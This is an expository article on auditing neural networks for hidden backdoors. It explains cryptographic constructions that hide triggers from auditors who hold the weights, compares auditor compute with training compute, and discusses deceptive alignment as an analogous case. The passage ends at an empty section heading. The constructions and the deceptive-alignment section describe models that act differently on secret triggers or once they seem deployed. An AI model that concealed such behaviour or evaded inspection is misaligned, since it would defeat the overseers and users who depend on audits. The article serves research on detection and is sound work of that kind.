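# Auditor compute versus model compute in white-box inspection of neural networks

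## Background: the auditor, the model and their budgets

In white-box inspection of a neural network, an auditor studies a finished model with full access to its architecture and weights, rather than only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. One purpose is to establish that the model has no hidden behaviour, such as switching to harmful answers when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. The party that produced the model is the trainer, who may or may not be honest.

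Running a model once takes far less compute than training it, so an auditor with a budget comparable to the trainer's can run and dissect the model trillions of times, which seems to give the auditor an advantage. Cryptographers have proved, though, that certain hidden behaviours are undetectable to any auditor whose search is bounded in a particular sense, even one with all the weights. Whether those theorems limit an auditor with a large budget and the training records depends on what "bounded" means and on how the budget compares numerically with the compute the search needs.

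### Weights, passes and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, with each layer feeding the next. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers once to produce an output. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a prediction of the next token. The model writes a reply one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out.

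Training produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that comes with no explanation. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how the network works through a vast number of examples while the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. The starting weights are usually random, because networks otherwise tend to get stuck in poor configurations. Each adjustment takes a forward pass to obtain the output, then a backward pass to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error.

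The random coins of a training run are the random numbers it uses. The training record consists of these coins, the data and its order, the code, the logs and any checkpoints (intermediate copies of the weights).

### A backdoor and its key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier on applications it has kept back, but good accuracy there is strong evidence only about how the classifier treats ordinary customers, and almost no evidence about how it treats rare, specially prepared inputs. A dishonest firm could build in a mechanism that approves any application after a slight change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, and then charge customers to make that change.

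They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, *Backdoor* and *Activate*. *Backdoor* trains a classifier and returns it with a backdoor key. *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ to which the classifier gives the opposite label. "Trigger" can mean either the change that flips the label or the altered input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish classifiers produced by *Backdoor* from those produced by the honest training procedure.

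A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, while a white-box auditor receives the complete description of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues define the white-box auditor as limited only in running time.

### "Efficient", by way of a combination lock

The owner of a combination lock with k ten-digit dials opens it by setting k dials, while a thief who has to guess may have to try all 10ᵏ combinations. Each extra dial adds one step for the owner and multiplies the number of combinations by ten. In cryptography, a number like k is called the security parameter, a size setting chosen so that the work needed for an attack grows with it. A procedure is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in k, such as k³ or 50k². The owner's procedure is efficient, but trying every combination is not, because 10ᵏ eventually exceeds every polynomial.

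Suppose that two factories make this lock, and that one of them secretly gives each lock a second combination. An examiner receives a lock that is equally likely to come from either factory, and has to say which one made it. If he can only try combinations, and has time for k³ of them, his chance of finding the second one is about k³/10ᵏ. That is 0.02% with six dials and less than two in a billion with twelve. If he doesn't find it, he can only guess. His chance of finding it is negligible, meaning that for large enough k it falls below one over any polynomial in k. The two factories' locks are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient examiner can beat guessing by more than a negligible margin.

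A real auditor would inspect the network's internals. White-box undetectability is the claim that even an auditor who can see every part of the network does no noticeably better than chance.

The definition describes growth, so it doesn't tell us whether one particular lock can be opened. A lock with three dials takes at most a thousand tries, however fast the number of tries grows with k. The word "efficient" therefore does not by itself rule out an auditor with a fixed but enormous budget. Whether that auditor can open the lock depends on how many dials the lock has.

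A stronger guarantee holds regardless of the auditor's computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors for which the honest and tampered models come from nearly the same distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computation can do only slightly better than guessing. In the lock analogy, every lock from both factories has a second combination by an accident of manufacture, and the dishonest factory differs only in keeping a record of it.

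### Four tasks that go by the name of auditing

"Checking a model for backdoors" can mean any of four tasks, and a result about one often doesn't apply to the others. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) gives the ideal order for a defender who can't access the training data: detecting that someone has poisoned the model, reconstructing the trigger, and then using the trigger both to repair the model and to spot triggered inputs in operation.

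Static detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without a suspect input to examine. *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that methods applied before deployment mainly test the model as a whole in this way, and that they often need weights, internal activations, clean data or many queries. A white-box auditor with a large budget has most of these resources.

Finding a trigger means producing an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. When a model has a single illicit trigger, this is nearly the same task as static detection. The two tasks differ in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues. An exhaustive search would find the planted secret, but honest models of the same kind also contain inputs with the same peculiar property, so finding one would not be evidence of tampering. In practice, ordinary words can also mislead the search. If the hidden behaviour is to read negative reviews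 as positive, many innocent words already push the model towards "positive" and give false signals to anyone searching for the planted phrase. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* reports that one recent method handles this problem and recovers the true phrase, for models that choose among a discrete set of responses. It claims that no earlier work had shown accurate recovery in a language model.

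In runtime detection, the auditor gets one particular input and has to judge whether it is setting off a backdoor. The auditor does not have to search for a trigger, because an attacker must supply one to use the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task because of the negative results on static detection. Runtime detection can also take little extra compute. The detector in *SpecGuard* needs no additional forward pass of the protected model when that model already runs with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up text generation. The detector also does not look for any one form of trigger, which matters because a trigger can be a word, a sentence structure or the length of the input.

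Repair, or mitigation, means removing or neutralising a backdoor, and it does not require knowing whether the model has one. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, one of the cryptographers behind the 2022 result, compared it to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not the hands were dirty. The obvious method is to train the model a little further on harmless examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that this can be ineffective for large models.

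### The two budgets in numbers

The compute needed to run or train a model can be estimated from its number of weights. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimates for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many, so training takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D training tokens.

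The estimate is close for real models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.14×10²³ training operations. The formula gives 3.15×10²³ operations.

The short formulas leave out attention, the step in which each token in a transformer draws on the tokens before it. Attention increases the compute for a forward pass by a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers). At a width of 10,000, plausible for a model of a hundred billion parameters, a context of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1%, while a context of 120,000 tokens doubles the compute. The short formulas are good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) arrives at the same ones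 for large N.

Consider a model with N = 10¹¹ parameters and D = 10¹³ training tokens:

- one forward pass for one token: 2 × 10¹¹ operations
- the whole of training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- passes that the training budget would pay for: 3 × 10¹³, or about 2⁴⁵

The last figure is 6ND divided by 2N, which is 3D, so the auditor's compute advantage grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on the size of the model. For GPT-3, which was trained on less data, the ratio was only about 2⁴⁰. Each forward pass handles only one token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, and the same budget covers about 3 × 10¹⁰ such replies.

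An auditor who may use as much compute as training did thus has about 2⁴⁵ times the compute of a single pass, plus all the weights and, in the best case, the training record. Intuitively, an auditor with these resources should be able to find anything hidden in the model, and this intuition has some basis. Any hidden mechanism is in weights that the auditor holds, and it must run within about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The auditor can stop that computation at any layer, change a value and run it again.

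The lock shows where the intuition is weak. With 3 × 10¹³ tries, a thief can test every combination of a thirteen-dial lock but less than a third of those of a fourteen-dial lock, which the owner still opens in fourteen turns. Testing prompts one by one has the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows 1.3 × 10¹⁴ different three-token prompts, more than four times the number of passes in the budget. For a large compute budget to help much, the auditor has to use it to exploit the structure of the weights or the history of the model, because trying every input exhausts the budget even on very short prompts.

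### Misbehaviour without an adversary

Much of the interest in backdoors within AI safety comes from a worry in which nobody plants anything. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves differently once there are clues that it is not. Such a model would be nearly identical to a trustworthy one on ordinary inputs and very different on a few others, which is also the description of a backdoored model. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion to the work of Christiano and colleagues, spells out the correspondence:

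| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Honest model | Robustly aligned model, which behaves well outside training too |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger: an input with clues that training is over |
| Adversary who tampers with the model | The ordinary training process |

The bottom row differs from the others because gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) has no intentions. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains the adversary as a worst-case assumption about training, made when a theorist cannot say what training will produce. Current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on the kind of input that occurs in training, but they give no good guarantees on other kinds of input.

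Under this assumption, positive results carry over to ordinary training more readily than negative ones. A method that catches every backdoor an adversary could plant would also catch the ones that training produces by accident. A proof that some adversary can defeat every efficient auditor is less informative about ordinary training, which may never produce the construction in the proof. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own negative result, which relies on heavy cryptographic machinery. They add that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. This seems right, since reverse-engineering ordinary networks is hard enough to be a research field of its own.

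The main difference between ordinary training and the signature-based construction of Goldwasser and colleagues is that ordinary training has no adversary who holds a key. In their construction, the network contains only what it needs to recognise a trigger, and the trainer keeps the secret key needed to make one, so an auditor who has the weights still cannot make triggers. If a model came to misbehave through ordinary training, its triggers would have to be things that occur in the world, such as signs of real deployment, and an auditor might be able to imitate those without breaking any cryptography.

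The lack of an adversary helps the auditor only in some respects. Christiano and colleagues' positive results on runtime detection require the trigger to be chosen at random. In deceptive alignment, the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so a defence that works by avoiding a random trigger may be useless.

The analogy is more encouraging about the training record. In the cryptographic construction that defeats runtime detection, an auditor with the key could easily tell the two models apart. Ordinary training produces no such key, but the Alignment Research Center suggests that the training history might serve the same purpose. Hilton concludes that people who look for deception inside models should also look at the training data, and at the model during training, to see when the behaviour appears. So far this argument rests on analogy and no theorem supports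 it.

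## Theorems that hide a backdoor from every efficient auditor

The proven results about undetectable behaviour involve an adversary, a trainer who tampers with the model and keeps a key. Goldwasser and colleagues gave three backdoor constructions in 2022. One works for any model but is undetectable only to an auditor who can query the model without seeing its weights. The other two are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights, but they work only for particular networks with a single hidden layer.

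### The definitions

The honest training algorithm, *Train*, and the dishonest one, *Backdoor*, take labelled examples and a size setting n, and return a classifier that labels each input −1 or +1. *Activate*, which uses the key to reverse an input's label, may move the input by at most a fixed distance γ, measured as either the number of changed coordinates or the Euclidean length of the change.

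Because training uses random coins, *Train* gives a probability distribution over honest classifiers at each n, and *Backdoor* gives a distribution over tampered ones. The auditor A receives one classifier and answers 1 for "tampered" or 0 for "honest". The auditor's advantage is

|Pr[A answers 1 on a tampered model] − Pr[A answers 1 on an honest model]|.

The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible in n for every polynomial-time auditor A and every data distribution. The white-box version differs from the black-box version only in letting A read the classifier's weights as well as query it.

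"Every auditor" includes one who has read the paper and knows exactly how *Backdoor* works, so the trainer's only secret is the key. The definition also depends on *Train*, the particular honest algorithm whose output a tampered model has to look like, so a theorem for one algorithm may not hold for another.

### Any model, seen from outside

A simplified version of the construction for arbitrary models uses a checksum. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one per group. A small circuit beside the original network counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and checks that the count is odd or even, as the group's bit specifies. If all n checks pass, the circuit overrides the network's output. Anyone who knows the string can make an input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, while an ordinary input passes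 with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Goldwasser and colleagues mention n = 2048 as a typical size. If an auditor used all 3 × 10¹³ forward passes from the earlier example to test inputs, the chance of matching the checksum would be about 10⁻⁶⁰³. But an auditor who looked inside the network would find the extra circuit and could read the string from it.

A digital signature scheme can protect a backdoor's secret key, but it doesn't hide the circuit that verifies signatures. The scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for verifying signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature with the public key alone. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the label specified by a designated bit of the message. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. To trigger the backdoor,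 the trainer writes a valid signature into the input, which changes at most n + 1 coordinates for an n-bit signature.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a valid signature to see any difference from the original model. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help, because no one can use signed messages to sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

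The theorem guarantees less against an auditor who has the weights. No efficient procedure can find an input on which the tampered and original models disagree, but the circuit that verifies signatures is visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote the verification step of one signature scheme as a four-layer network, partly with sine units, that might pass for a trained one, but they could not prove that it would. For now, a white-box auditor may well detect this backdoor and still be unable to produce a single trigger. Detection alone is enough for many purposes, because a loan classifier has no legitimate reason to contain a signature check.

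### Fourier features, with all the weights in view

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with the random numbers used in training. They apply this to Random Fourier Features, a learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the trainer draws a vector g of d weights from the standard normal distribution, along with a random phase b, and never adjusts either. On an input x the unit outputs

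cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. Training adjusts only the output weights, and the classifier returns the sign of the weighted sum of the hidden units.

The dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector ω, which serves as the backdoor key. Each g then comes from a distribution in which ⟨g, ω⟩ is almost always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Everything else follows the honest algorithm, on the honest data. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds ω to the input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by 2π times a half-integer, which is an odd number of half-turns, and an odd number of half-turns reverses the sign of a cosine. Every hidden unit changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever output weights the training found. (Because the half-integers are only approximate, the proof needs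 the input not to lie extremely close to the boundary between the two labels.)

Honest weight vectors form a round cloud, while tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers, which is why the literature calls the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor who knew ω could compute ⟨g, ω⟩ for each hidden unit and see the values cluster at the half-integers, but ω is hard to find. In 100 dimensions the construction uses an ω of length 20, and the clustering is visible only when a guess is less than one unit from ω. That leaves more than 10¹³⁰ candidates, so an auditor needs a faster method than trying each one.

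Distinguishing the layers from the round cloud is a variant of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang defined that problem in 2021 and showed that an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that no such quantum algorithm exists.

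The proof of undetectability is a reduction: it turns any successful auditor into a solver for the hard problem.

1. The solver receives a batch of vectors, either all from the round cloud or all from the layers of some unknown ω, and has to say which.
2. It uses the vectors as the hidden weights of a network, draws the phases and trains the output weights on data in the usual way.
3. If the vectors came from the round cloud, the result is distributed exactly like an honest network. If they came from the layers, it is distributed exactly like a tampered one.
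4. The solver gives the network to the auditor and repeats the auditor's verdict as its own.

The solver has the same advantage as the auditor and uses the compute of one training run plus one audit. If the audit is efficient, the solver is too, and the lattice assumption is false.

This argument applies to any efficient auditing method, including statistical tests on the weights, dissection of the network's circuits and methods that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the auditor has the training data and the random coins, since the suspicious coins are the hidden weights themselves. It would not apply if the auditor could verify that the coins came from an honest source.

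In this construction, unlike the one based on signatures, anyone who sees an input before and after backdoor activation can subtract one from the other to get ω, then use it to flip the label of any other input.

### One layer of ReLU units

The third construction uses ReLU hidden units, each of which outputs ⟨g, x⟩ when that number is positive and zero otherwise. The weights g are again random and fixed. The classifier averages the hidden units' outputs and labels the input positive if the average exceeds a threshold τ.

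Here the trainer picks a secret direction ν with fewer non-zero coordinates than the square root of its dimension. The tampered weights are normally distributed, as in an honest network, except that their variance along ν is 1 + θ instead of 1. Adding a multiple of ν to an input makes the values ⟨g, x⟩ spread more widely. Since the ReLU keeps only the positive values, the wider spread raises their average above the threshold. This backdoor can change an output from negative to positive, but not the reverse.

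The auditor again receives the full description of the network and must detect slightly higher variance in one sparse direction. This problem is called sparse PCA (principal component analysis), and its presumed hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose that in a group of n people, each pair is independently acquainted with probability one half, and then some k of them are secretly all made acquainted with one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect this change when k is much smaller than √n. This foundation is weaker than the lattice one in one respect, because there is no proof that solving these random instances would also solve the worst cases of some well-studied problem.

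Both white-box constructions depend on a hidden layer that training does not change. In practice, trainers adjust all the layers by gradient descent, so Goldwasser and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. A 2026 construction cited by Bogdanov and colleagues comes somewhat closer to practice by applying the sparse PCA idea to pre-trained image classifiers.

### Deeper networks, by way of obfuscation

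Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could both withstand white-box inspection and be non-replicable. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues construct such a backdoor for deep networks using a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart. Cryptographers have candidate constructions based on reasonably standard assumptions.

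The trainer converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, inserts the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. The circuit contains this output, and the backdoor activates only if the least significant bits of the input contain both a seed that produces it and, as before, a valid signature.

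An efficient auditor can't detect this because two steps turn the honest model into the tampered one, and the auditor can't notice either step. The first step adds the backdoor with a truly random stored number. There are 2^(2λ) possible numbers of that length, and at most 2^λ of them come from any seed. So with probability at least 1 − 2^(−λ), no input can open the backdoor, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as the honest one. The obfuscator guarantees that the auditor can't tell the obfuscated forms of two such circuits apart. The second step replaces the random number with the stretched seed, which no efficient auditor can distinguish from a random number.

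The construction uses a generator because an ordinary hard problem would not be enough to hide the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues consider a backdoor that any solution to a logical formula activates, with an unsolvable formula in the honest models. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve all such formulas. But the auditor faces only one formula, and for any fixed solvable formula, a trivial algorithm exists with the solution written into it. Undetectability therefore requires the stronger assumption that every efficient algorithm fails on random instances of the problem.

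The theorem compares tampered obfuscated networks with honest obfuscated ones, so it assumes that honest trainers also convert their networks to circuits, obfuscate them and convert them back before release. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, and point out that Microsoft distributes Office as binary code without the source. That is a fair description of commercial software, but it fits an audit poorly, because an auditor who can demand the weights can presumably also refuse an obfuscated model. Where obfuscation is unusual, its presence is also a reason for suspicion. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the method is far too inefficient for practical use and that its honest models are contrived.

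Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the method to language models. The delivered model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a hidden message in the prompt switches between them. Their example of a hidden message is a pattern of deliberate typing errors, each standing for one bit. They assume that a suitable encoding exists. This version has no signature check, so anyone who decoded one triggered prompt could reuse its seed.

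### How much compute "efficient" allows

White-box undetectability means that for every polynomial-time auditor and every polynomial p, there is a size n₀ such that the auditor's advantage is below 1/p(n) at every n above n₀. The size n₀ can depend on the auditor and on p.

The theorem covers an auditor whose compute is any fixed multiple of a forward pass. In the Fourier-features network, a forward pass takes about 2md operations for m hidden units and d input coordinates, so even a million forward passes take polynomial time. The theorem also covers an auditor with as much compute as the whole training run, or n³ times as much, because Goldwasser and colleagues define a training algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time. The proof requires this because the solver in the reduction has to carry out a training run itself. The ratio of auditor compute to model compute makes no difference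 to the result as long as it grows at most polynomially.

As with the three-dial lock, though, the claim by itself implies nothing about one network of fixed size, because n₀ could be larger than the network in question. Suppose, with an invented growth rate, that the best attack on some construction takes 1.1ⁿ operations, which is not efficient. Compare its cost with the model of 10¹¹ parameters from the background section, which uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per pass and 6 × 10²⁴ for its training:

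| Size n | Operations for the attack | In terms of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 13 forward passes |
| 600 | 7 × 10²⁴ | slightly more than the training run |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ training runs |

At the smallest of these sizes, the backdoor is trivial to find in practice, even though it is undetectable in theory. The table also shows that the trainer can cancel a tenfold increase in the auditor's compute by adding only about 24 to n.

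The word "efficient" can also mislead because it includes audits that need too much compute to run in practice, and the theorem rules those out too. For example, an audit that takes n¹⁰ operations is efficient by definition, but at n = 1,000 it needs 10³⁰ operations, more than a hundred thousand times the compute used for training.

The reduction is more informative than the asymptotic statement because it holds at every size. Suppose cryptographers estimate that solving the underlying problem with a noticeable advantage, at the exact dimensions of a given network, takes at least 10³⁰ operations. Then training and audit together must also take at least 10³⁰, and if training uses 6 × 10²⁴, the audit must account for nearly all of them. Judging whether a well-funded auditor can succeed therefore requires an estimate of how hard the underlying problem is at that network's dimensions.

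That size may be much smaller than the size of the network suggests. A trigger that alters every coordinate of an input is conspicuous, so Goldwasser and colleagues confine the key to a few coordinates and draw the weights for all the others honestly. If the input has D coordinates, the key occupies about D^(1/c) of them, where c is a constant the trainer chooses. A larger c makes the trigger subtler but weakens the guarantee of concealment. For an input of 10,000 coordinates and c = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates, and the proof rests on the hardness of a problem in 100 dimensions. With c = 4 it changes only 10, and a ten-dimensional problem is small enough to solve by brute force. A real auditor would still have to find those ten coordinates, but the proof does not rely on that difficulty.

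The obfuscated networks are less constrained in this way. Their security depends on the length of the seed and on the obfuscator's setting. The trainer can increase both with only polynomial growth in the size of the model, if the input has enough spare bits to carry the seed and the signature.

### What the Fourier-features key is worth

The theorems so far concern whether an auditor can notice a backdoor, not whether its key gives the trainer any power that other people lack. In the Fourier-features construction the key apparently gives no such power. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, measure backdoor strength as a ratio that compares the best adversarial example an efficient outsider can find with the one the key provides. The ratio is above one when the key gives an advantage. For this construction it is below one, so someone without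 the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the trainer can make with it.

Bogdanov and colleagues state this without a derivation, but the size of the key makes it plausible. When an input moves by a vector δ of length ‖δ‖, the correlation between a hidden unit's old and new outputs falls as exp(−2π²‖δ‖²). After a move of length one half, in almost any direction, the correlation is below 1%. The key has a length of at least 2, and of 20 when it occupies 100 coordinates. The hidden layer's output becomes almost unrelated to its original output long before the input has moved by the length of the key, and an outsider who tries a few short moves has a good chance of changing the label.

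The ReLU construction seems to have a similar weakness. When θ = 1, the variance along the secret direction is twice the normal variance. A trainer who adds a vector of length 2 along that direction raises the average output of the hidden units from about 0.40 to about 1.20. An outsider who adds a vector of the same length in an arbitrary direction raises it to about 0.89, and needs a length of 2.8 to reach 1.20. Knowing the secret direction therefore reduces the size of the change needed by only a factor of √2.

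None of this affects undetectability. The reduction does not depend on what the key can do, so an auditor still cannot tell a tampered Fourier-features network from an honest one without solving the lattice problem. But the trainer loses its advantage. In the bank example, customers could work out for themselves the changes to their applications that the dishonest firm would be selling them.

Undetectability also means that an outsider's search must succeed about equally often on tampered and honest networks. If it succeeded only on tampered ones, it would be an efficient test for tampering, which the theorem rules out. Honest networks of this kind were therefore never robust to changes of that size. To learn whether someone could flip the bank's decisions with a small change, an auditor can search for such changes directly, because the theorem prevents the auditor only from learning whether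 the trainer tampered with the random numbers.

The signature-based and obfuscated classifiers don't share this weakness, because using their backdoors requires a signature that outsiders can't forge. Outsiders may still find any adversarial examples the original network already had, so the key gives its holder the greatest advantage when the original network was robust.

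## Theorems about an auditor with unlimited compute

The 2022 constructions that withstand white-box inspection hide a backdoor only from auditors with limited compute. An auditor with unlimited compute can find the backdoor by trying every key. For the Fourier-features network, the auditor tests candidates for the secret vector ω on a fine grid until one puts ⟨g, ω⟩ close to a half-integer for every hidden unit. In an honest network, a given candidate puts ⟨g, ω⟩ within 0.05 of a half-integer for each hidden unit with probability about 0.1, so it does this for all of a thousand hidden units with probability about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The grid has far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so a false match is very unlikely.

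A more general method, which doesn't require recognising a key, is to calculate how likely each algorithm, honest or dishonest, was to produce this exact model and pick the likelier one. How often this works depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of models, which is half the total absolute difference between their probability densities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses a classical result to show that the lowest possible error rate is ½ − TV/2 when both cases are equally likely beforehand. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible auditor is wrong 45% of the time.

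The calculation requires the auditor to know both distributions, and compute can't replace that knowledge. Pichler and colleagues consider an attacker who swaps some training examples for poisoned ones, and a detector that has to work against every such attack without knowing which one to expect. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing, even if it sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. If it is finite, the size of the training set has to be at least roughly the square root of that number. For 28-by-28 greyscale images, a detector with 10% error would need more than 10⁹⁴⁰ training images, assuming that clean and poisoned examples may overlap by 1%. These are worst-case results, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed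 in specific scenarios.

### A random layer with a planted vector

Bogdanov and colleagues found a backdoor for which the distance is small even when the auditor knows both algorithms completely. Their networks satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The entries are independent standard normal numbers, and training never changes them.
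- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink any distance by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are lists of n whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has precedents, but together they exclude most networks in use. Ordinary training violates the first constraint because it changes the first layer. A standard ReLU violates the second because it turns all negative numbers into zero, so the construction uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small slope instead. A later layer with fewer outputs than inputs also violates the second constraint, and a classifier with ten classes would normally have such a layer.

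The trainer chooses a secret vector z, whose n entries are each +1 or −1, then draws the rows of A from the normal distribution under the condition that each row's inner product with z is tiny. The trainer does the rest of the training honestly. To use the backdoor, the trainer adds z to an input x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer's output barely changes, and the later layers can't magnify the difference by much.

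Here every coordinate of the input changes but the output stays nearly the same, unlike in the backdoors described so far, where a small change to the input flips the output. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a collision. In a system that compares images by their output vectors, whoever knows z could make two different images count as a match.

### What Theorem 7 guarantees

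The main result, Theorem 7, covers both concealment and the power of the key. For concealment, the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound applies to the full description of the model, including every weight, and requires no cryptographic assumption.

For collisions, the backdoor strength is the smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the gap that the key gives. It is at least of the order of

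s^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)),

where d is the number of layers, s is the slope of the leaky ReLU, ε is any positive constant, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches different directions. This claim does need an assumption, which Bogdanov and colleagues name as the hardness of Learning With Errors, the standard problem of which Continuous Learning With Errors is a variant. If someone broke it, the tampering would stay hidden, but the key might no longer give the trainer any advantage.

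The important factor is 2^(n/m), which grows exponentially as the first layer compresses more. Adding layers reduces the formula's value. With the common default slope of 0.01, each layer divides it by 100, so a ten-layer network needs n/m above 66 just to offset that reduction.

Let N(A) be the number of vectors of plus and minus ones that satisfy the trainer's condition for a matrix A. Choosing z first makes a matrix more likely in proportion to N(A), so the likelihood ratio that an unlimited auditor would calculate is N(A) divided by its average over honest matrices. The best possible test is therefore to count the solutions and answer "tampered" if there are more than usual. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that when n is much larger than m, nearly all honest matrices have nearly the same number of solutions, so even this test can barely distinguish tampered matrices from honest ones.

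An auditor who makes one pass over the first layer's weights can detect this backdoor almost as well as an auditor with unlimited compute. Planting the backdoor removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the sum of the squared entries of A by about m. In honest matrices that sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Computing the sum therefore gives the auditor an advantage of the order of √(m/n), and the upper bound shows that no auditor can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

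An advantage of √(m/n) shrinks as n/m grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so an auditor could pool evidence over many models from one trainer. At n/m = 10,000, the planting shifts the sum of squares by only 0.7% of a standard deviation in one model, but pooling about 100,000 independently drawn models would increase the shift to two standard deviations.

### Finding a collision without detecting tampering

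An auditor with unlimited compute can still find z by trying all 2ⁿ vectors whose entries are +1 or −1. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the definition of backdoor strength makes sense only for efficient outsiders, because exhaustive search would give anyone collisions at least as good as the trainer's.

But finding such a vector doesn't show that anyone planted it. There are 2ⁿ vectors of plus and minus ones and only m entries in Az, which leaves n/m binary digits for each entry. Some vectors should therefore make every entry about 2^(n/m) times smaller than usual by chance. When n = 100 and m = 10, an honest matrix has on average about a hundred vectors that reduce every entry to at most 2⁻⁹ of its typical size. In a tampered matrix, the trainer's z is equally likely to be any of the vectors that satisfy the condition. An auditor who knew that the model had been tampered with and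 had the complete list of these vectors could still only guess which one was the key.

Someone knows a collision in one of the two models, and nobody knows one in the other. This difference comes from how the models were made and leaves almost no trace in the weights. Every model of this kind contains collisions, so an auditor who cares about collisions themselves has reason to object to the whole architecture. To find out whether the trainer cheated, an auditor needs evidence from outside the weights, such as a record of the random coins that produced A.

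If the underlying problem is hard, a person who presents a strong collision almost certainly took part in drawing the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use this to prove ownership by revealing the key z, which anyone can check by comparing the model's outputs on z and on the all-zero input. A dishonest trainer who uses the key also risks revealing it, because an auditor who sees a triggered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the key, as in the Fourier-features construction.

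### Cryptographic hardness in an ordinary random layer

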